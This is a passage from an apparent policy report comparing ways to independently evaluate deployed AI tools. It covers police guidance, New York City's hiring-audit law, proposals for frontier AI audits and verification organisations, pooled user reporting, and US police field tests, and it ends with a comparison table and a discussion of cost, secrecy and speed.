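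British police forces have non-binding guidance that directly addresses effectiveness. The College of Policing's *Impact evaluation*, part of its 2025 guidance on AI, calls a randomised trial the most robust method and asks forces to track what staff do with any hours saved. It says forces "should consider" an independent evaluator, such as a local university, for higher-risk tools, especially those with little or only internal testing. A tool intended for national use will "almost certainly" need one.

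The College suggests that a force without money for an evaluation could persuade the supplier to pay for it, because a good result would help the supplier sell to other forces. The funder would then have a commercial interest in a good result. A written agreement that the university will publish whatever it finds would reduce that risk, but the guidance does not ask for one. It does ask forces to send every evaluation to the College, whatever the outcome, which should make selective reporting harder.

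A university partner named on a report may also have less control over the evaluation than readers would assume. Adan and colleagues describe a 2025 international exercise in which Kenya's AI Safety Institute wrote tasks and translated test data, but there is no record of it running the models. In their sample of African projects, evaluators who designed a test but didn't control the resources to run it were at most partly independent. Similarly, academics could design a police trial well and still depend on the force for call logs and permission to continue into a second year.

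### New York City's hiring law

New York City requires outside audits of some deployed AI. Its Local Law 144, enforced since July 2023, requires employers who screen candidates with certain automated tools to have had the tool audited for bias within the past year and to publish a summary of the audit. The auditor cannot have helped to develop or use the tool, but the employer or the vendor can choose and pay the auditor. The audit compares how often the tool selects people of different sexes and ethnic groups. It does not test whether the people selected do the job well, and the law does not require an employer to stop using a tool after a poor result.

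In December 2025 the New York State Comptroller published an audit of how the city enforced the law. The city's consumer and worker protection department had reviewed 32 companies and found one breach, while the state's auditors found at least 17 potential breaches at the same companies. The department relied heavily on complaints, but a rejected candidate can't easily tell that software was involved, let alone that an audit is missing.

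This is good evidence that a duty to hire an auditor achieves little if nobody checks whether employers comply. It is weaker evidence that the auditors were lenient, because the comptroller examined the city's enforcement and did not repeat the bias audits. Like these employers, some Gujarat plants hired their own auditors, and back-checks there revealed false reports. Similar checks on a random sample of New York's audits would show whether the same thing happens there.

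### Proposals written for AI developers

Most of the 2026 proposals for independent auditing concern the companies that build the most capable general-purpose models. *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) proposes that outside auditors get deep access to these companies' confidential information and check their claims about safety and security. Companies and auditors would disclose their financial ties, and anyone moving between the two would wait out a cooling-off period. Standard terms would make it harder to shop for a lenient auditor, and a separate "auditor of auditors" could revoke an auditor's accreditation. Brundage and colleagues also call for urgent work on making auditors less dependent on fees from the companies they audit.

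Kalkar, Chowdhury and colleagues (2026), in *Key Institutional Considerations for Designing Effective Independent Verification Organizations*, go further on payment. Companies would pay compulsory fees into a pool, and a fund administrator that they do not govern would assign and pay the evaluator. The process would run as follows:

- Qualified evaluators bid by submitting a plan that sets out the question, the version of the system, the methods and the evidence they need.
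- An allocation committee assesses their competence first and compares prices only among bids that are good enough.
- The company can object to an evaluator with a documented conflict of interest or a lack of qualifications, but cannot pick a replacement.
- The fund pays when the evaluator completes agreed stages of the work. It pays no more for a favourable result or for finding more failures.
- An oversight body re-examines a random selection of evaluations, along with high-stakes cases and those that attract credible complaints.

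This resembles the Gujarat reform, but the evaluators compete on quality for work instead of being assigned it purely by lot. That should help in a field with few qualified people. It also gives the committee discretion, which a company could try to influence.

American legislators have started to recognise such evaluators, but few laws require anyone to use them. Kalkar and colleagues report that California passed a law in September 2026 to designate verification organisations but left their use voluntary. Connecticut has a voluntary pilot with up to five organisations, and companies that pass can use the result as supporting evidence in civil cases. Illinois will require yearly outside audits of large frontier developers from 2028, but only on catastrophic risks. None of these laws requires a police force or a hospital to show that its AI tool improves anything.

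### What would have to change for deployers

Kalkar and colleagues want verification to cover organisations that use AI as well as those that build it. They would tie each finding to one version of a system, used for one purpose in one setting. A result from one hospital would not automatically count for another with different patients and staff.

Evaluating effectiveness would require further changes. An auditor can examine a developer's model after it is finished, but a police force needs to set up a comparison group before it deploys a tool, so the duty to evaluate would have to begin when the force signs the contract. The evaluator would also need the power to decide which stations wait for the tool, or at least to reject a plan that gives it to every station at once.

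Access is also more complicated because different parties hold the evidence. The deployer has records of outcomes, such as solved burglaries, while the vendor may have the usage logs and the dates of software updates. Kalkar and colleagues describe a case in which Michigan's state auditor asked the unemployment agency for data about an algorithmic system. The agency relied on an outside developer to extract the data and failed to supply credible, complete and timely records. A duty to share data would leave gaps like this one if it applied only to the vendor or only to the deployer.

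Kalkar and colleagues propose that an evaluator who never receives the data be able to report "insufficient evidence" as a valid finding. A hospital that knows its tool has had no effect could then not get a pass by withholding the data, but it could still avoid a published finding of no benefit. It would therefore have a reason to withhold the data unless the funder treated both findings alike, for example by renewing the contract only after a positive result.

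That rule would be harsh on a small hospital that shared everything but had too few patients for a clear answer. Kalkar and colleagues would have the evaluator disclose where evidence was missing and whether it did not exist or the organisation had withheld it. A funder could then give the small hospital more time but refuse to renew the contract of one that withheld evidence.

They would also require a public statement of the overall result and its limits, while the full report would go to the company and the oversight body. If a deployer publishes effectiveness figures, the public statement should include the estimated effect and its margin of error, so that readers can compare the estimate with the deployer's claim.

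### Reports from the people affected

*Aggregated Individual Reporting for Post-Deployment Evaluation* (Dai, Raji and colleagues, 2026) proposes schemes that don't depend on the deployer's records. People report problems with a particular AI system, and someone analyses the reports together. The vendor, the deployer or an outside body could run such a scheme. A vendor can fix the system quickly but can also ignore the results, while an outside body can only press for changes.

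The US system for reporting vaccine side effects works this way. Doctors had noticed heart inflammation after COVID-19 vaccination, and analysis of the pooled reports helped show that younger men were at higher risk. By contrast, the US consumer finance regulator forwards each complaint to the bank concerned, which must reply. Dai and colleagues know of no enforcement or legislation that resulted from patterns in those complaints, although academics have found worrying ones.

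People can also collect data on outcomes that a company would otherwise keep to itself. The FairFare project pools pay data from ride-hailing drivers, and Dai and colleagues report that its statistics helped drivers to organise and influenced legislation.

The number of reports is a poor measure of how common a problem is. Suppose a fraud-detection tool wrongly stops benefits for 500 people in each of two cities. If one in five of them complains in the first city and one in fifty in the second, the reporting scheme receives 100 reports from the first and 10 from the second. Many people also never learn that a tool was involved, and successes, such as a prevented burglary, go unreported. Pooled reports can reveal harm that an efficacy figure leaves out, but they cannot replace the figure.

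### Published field tests for American police

The oldest of these proposals is also the most specific about police tools. In September 2024 the National Artificial Intelligence Advisory Committee (NAIAC), which advises the US president, approved recommendations from its law enforcement subcommittee. NAIAC's *Field Testing of Law Enforcement AI Tools* (2024) recommends that federal police agencies measure how they perform without a tool, choose a test method, and publish the plan and the results, even if they decide not to adopt the tool. An agency could skip the test if another had already tried the tool under very similar conditions. State and local forces would get federal money and research support to run joint tests at several sites.

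The subcommittee included people from the police, universities and the ACLU, and from two vendors, Palantir and the facial recognition company Rank One Computing. The vendors' staff therefore helped write a recommendation that would expose failing products.

An accompanying checklist ranks methods from matched case studies, the weakest, to randomised trials in which officers do not know whether a recommendation comes from the AI. It cites a study of Miami's crime centre, in which the odds of a case being cleared were 66% higher with the centre's help than in similar cases without it. If police would otherwise clear 40% of such cases, they would clear about 53% with the centre's help, an increase of about a third rather than 66%. The researchers allowed for the neighbourhood and the type of crime, but detectives may have turned to the centre when they knew that a camera had filmed the suspect.

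The recommendation to publish has not become a federal requirement. The budget office's 2025 rules replaced those NAIAC had wanted to strengthen and do not require agencies to publish field-test plans or results. An OECD database entry, *National Artificial Intelligence Advisory Committee*, lists the law enforcement subcommittee as inactive, with 2024 as its first and last year. NIST's page *National Artificial Intelligence Advisory Committee (NAIAC)*, updated in July 2026, still includes a call for nominations to both bodies but lists no scheduled meetings.

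### The arrangements compared

| Arrangement | Who appoints the evaluator | Who pays | Who holds the outcome data | Who may publish | Who checks the evaluator | Can a poor result end the contract? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| US federal rules | The agency, from its own staff | The agency | The agency | The agency | The budget office can ask for records | The agency decides |
| EU AI Act | No evaluator of effectiveness required | Not applicable | The deployer | The deployer | Not applicable | The deployer decides |
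| College of Policing guidance | The force | The force, a public funder or the supplier | The force | The force, which should also send results to the College | Peer reviewers, if the force shares the evaluation | The chief constable decides |
| New York City's bias audits | The employer or vendor | The employer or vendor | The employer and vendor | The employer, which must post a summary | The city enforces the law, but has no routine back-checks | The law does not require it |
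| Frontier audits (proposed) | The developer, under standard terms | Usually the developer | The developer | The auditor and developer, with secrets removed | An "auditor of auditors" | Only if buyers insist on an audit |
| Verification organisations (proposed) | A fund administrator | Companies, through a compulsory pool | The developer and deployer, which must share it | Every evaluation leads to a public statement | An oversight body | The buyer or a regulator decides |
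| Pooled reports (proposed) | Whoever runs the scheme | Not settled | The scheme | Whoever runs the scheme | Not settled | Only if the organiser has power over the contract |
| US police field tests (proposed) | The police agency | The agency, or federal grants for local forces | The police agency | The agency, which must publish plans and results | Readers can compare the results with the plan | The agency decides |

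Only the verification organisations would stop the organisation under evaluation from choosing its own evaluator, and no deployer has yet gone through that process as proposed. The option in the last column needs no new institution, because a deployer can write into the contract that it will renew only if the tool achieves a stated effect. This raises the vendor's reward for a good figure, so someone other than the vendor should control the outcome record.

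### Cost, secrecy and speed

Independent evaluation is expensive, and most deployers are small. The Federation of American Scientists' *How to Safely Bring AI into Law Enforcement* reports that about three-quarters of America's 18,000 police agencies have fewer than 25 officers. Even with outside funding, many of them have too few cases to learn much from their own trial. If a tool raised the share of burglaries solved from 10% to 12%, a trial would need about 3,800 burglaries with the tool and 3,800 without it to have an 80% chance of detecting the difference. A town with 100 burglaries a year would need more than 75 years to reach that total.

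Small forces therefore need to share a trial, as NAIAC recommended, or rely on central testing. The Federation of American Scientists proposes that the National Institute of Justice, the Justice Department's research arm, test every product that drafts police reports and send the results to all agencies. Central tests suit questions about accuracy. In experiments at Carnegie Mellon University, experienced officers who corrected prepared reports missed serious errors, such as a false statement that a suspect was holding a knife. But the time a tool saves depends on how each department works, so measuring it requires trials in several departments.

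Vendors often object that evaluation would expose their trade secrets. This is a serious problem for audits of frontier developers, because auditors may need to examine how a company built its model. Brundage and colleagues propose letting a few auditors see the most sensitive material on the company's premises under a strict non-disclosure agreement. Evaluating effectiveness requires much less access. The Manchester trial of Draft One measured time from the police department's own records system, and nobody had to see the software's code. Deployers usually hold the more sensitive material, such as victims' names and patients' notes, which belongs in a secure research facility. Kalkar and colleagues add that confidentiality rules must not let a company suppress an important finding.

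Evaluators also have interests of their own. Kalkar and colleagues belong to organisations that promote or carry out AI evaluation, and a compulsory fund would create steady demand for that work. They would bar evaluators from selling advice to the companies they assess, and from assessing any company in which they or their close family hold shares. They offer no comparable remedy for political or ideological bias, which they say needs more research. Pre-registration helps because it commits critics and supporters of police technology to the same measure of success.

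The remaining objection is that a tool may change before anyone finishes evaluating it. Leading developers release a new model about every two months, according to Kalkar and colleagues, while many of the trials described earlier took a year or more. In METR's studies of programmers, the estimated effect of AI changed from a slowdown to a speed-up within months, although the later estimate was unreliable. Brundage and colleagues propose that audit findings state their assumptions and expire automatically when those assumptions no longer hold.

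An evaluation that identifies a bottleneck can remain useful after the tool is updated. In England, software sped up patients' X-ray reports, but they waited as long as before for a CT scan, and a more accurate version would not have created more scanning appointments. For tools that change quickly, a deployer could keep a small, randomly chosen group of stations or clinics without the tool and choose a new group every few months. The comparison would then continue through each update, though a few places at a time would go without a possibly useful tool.
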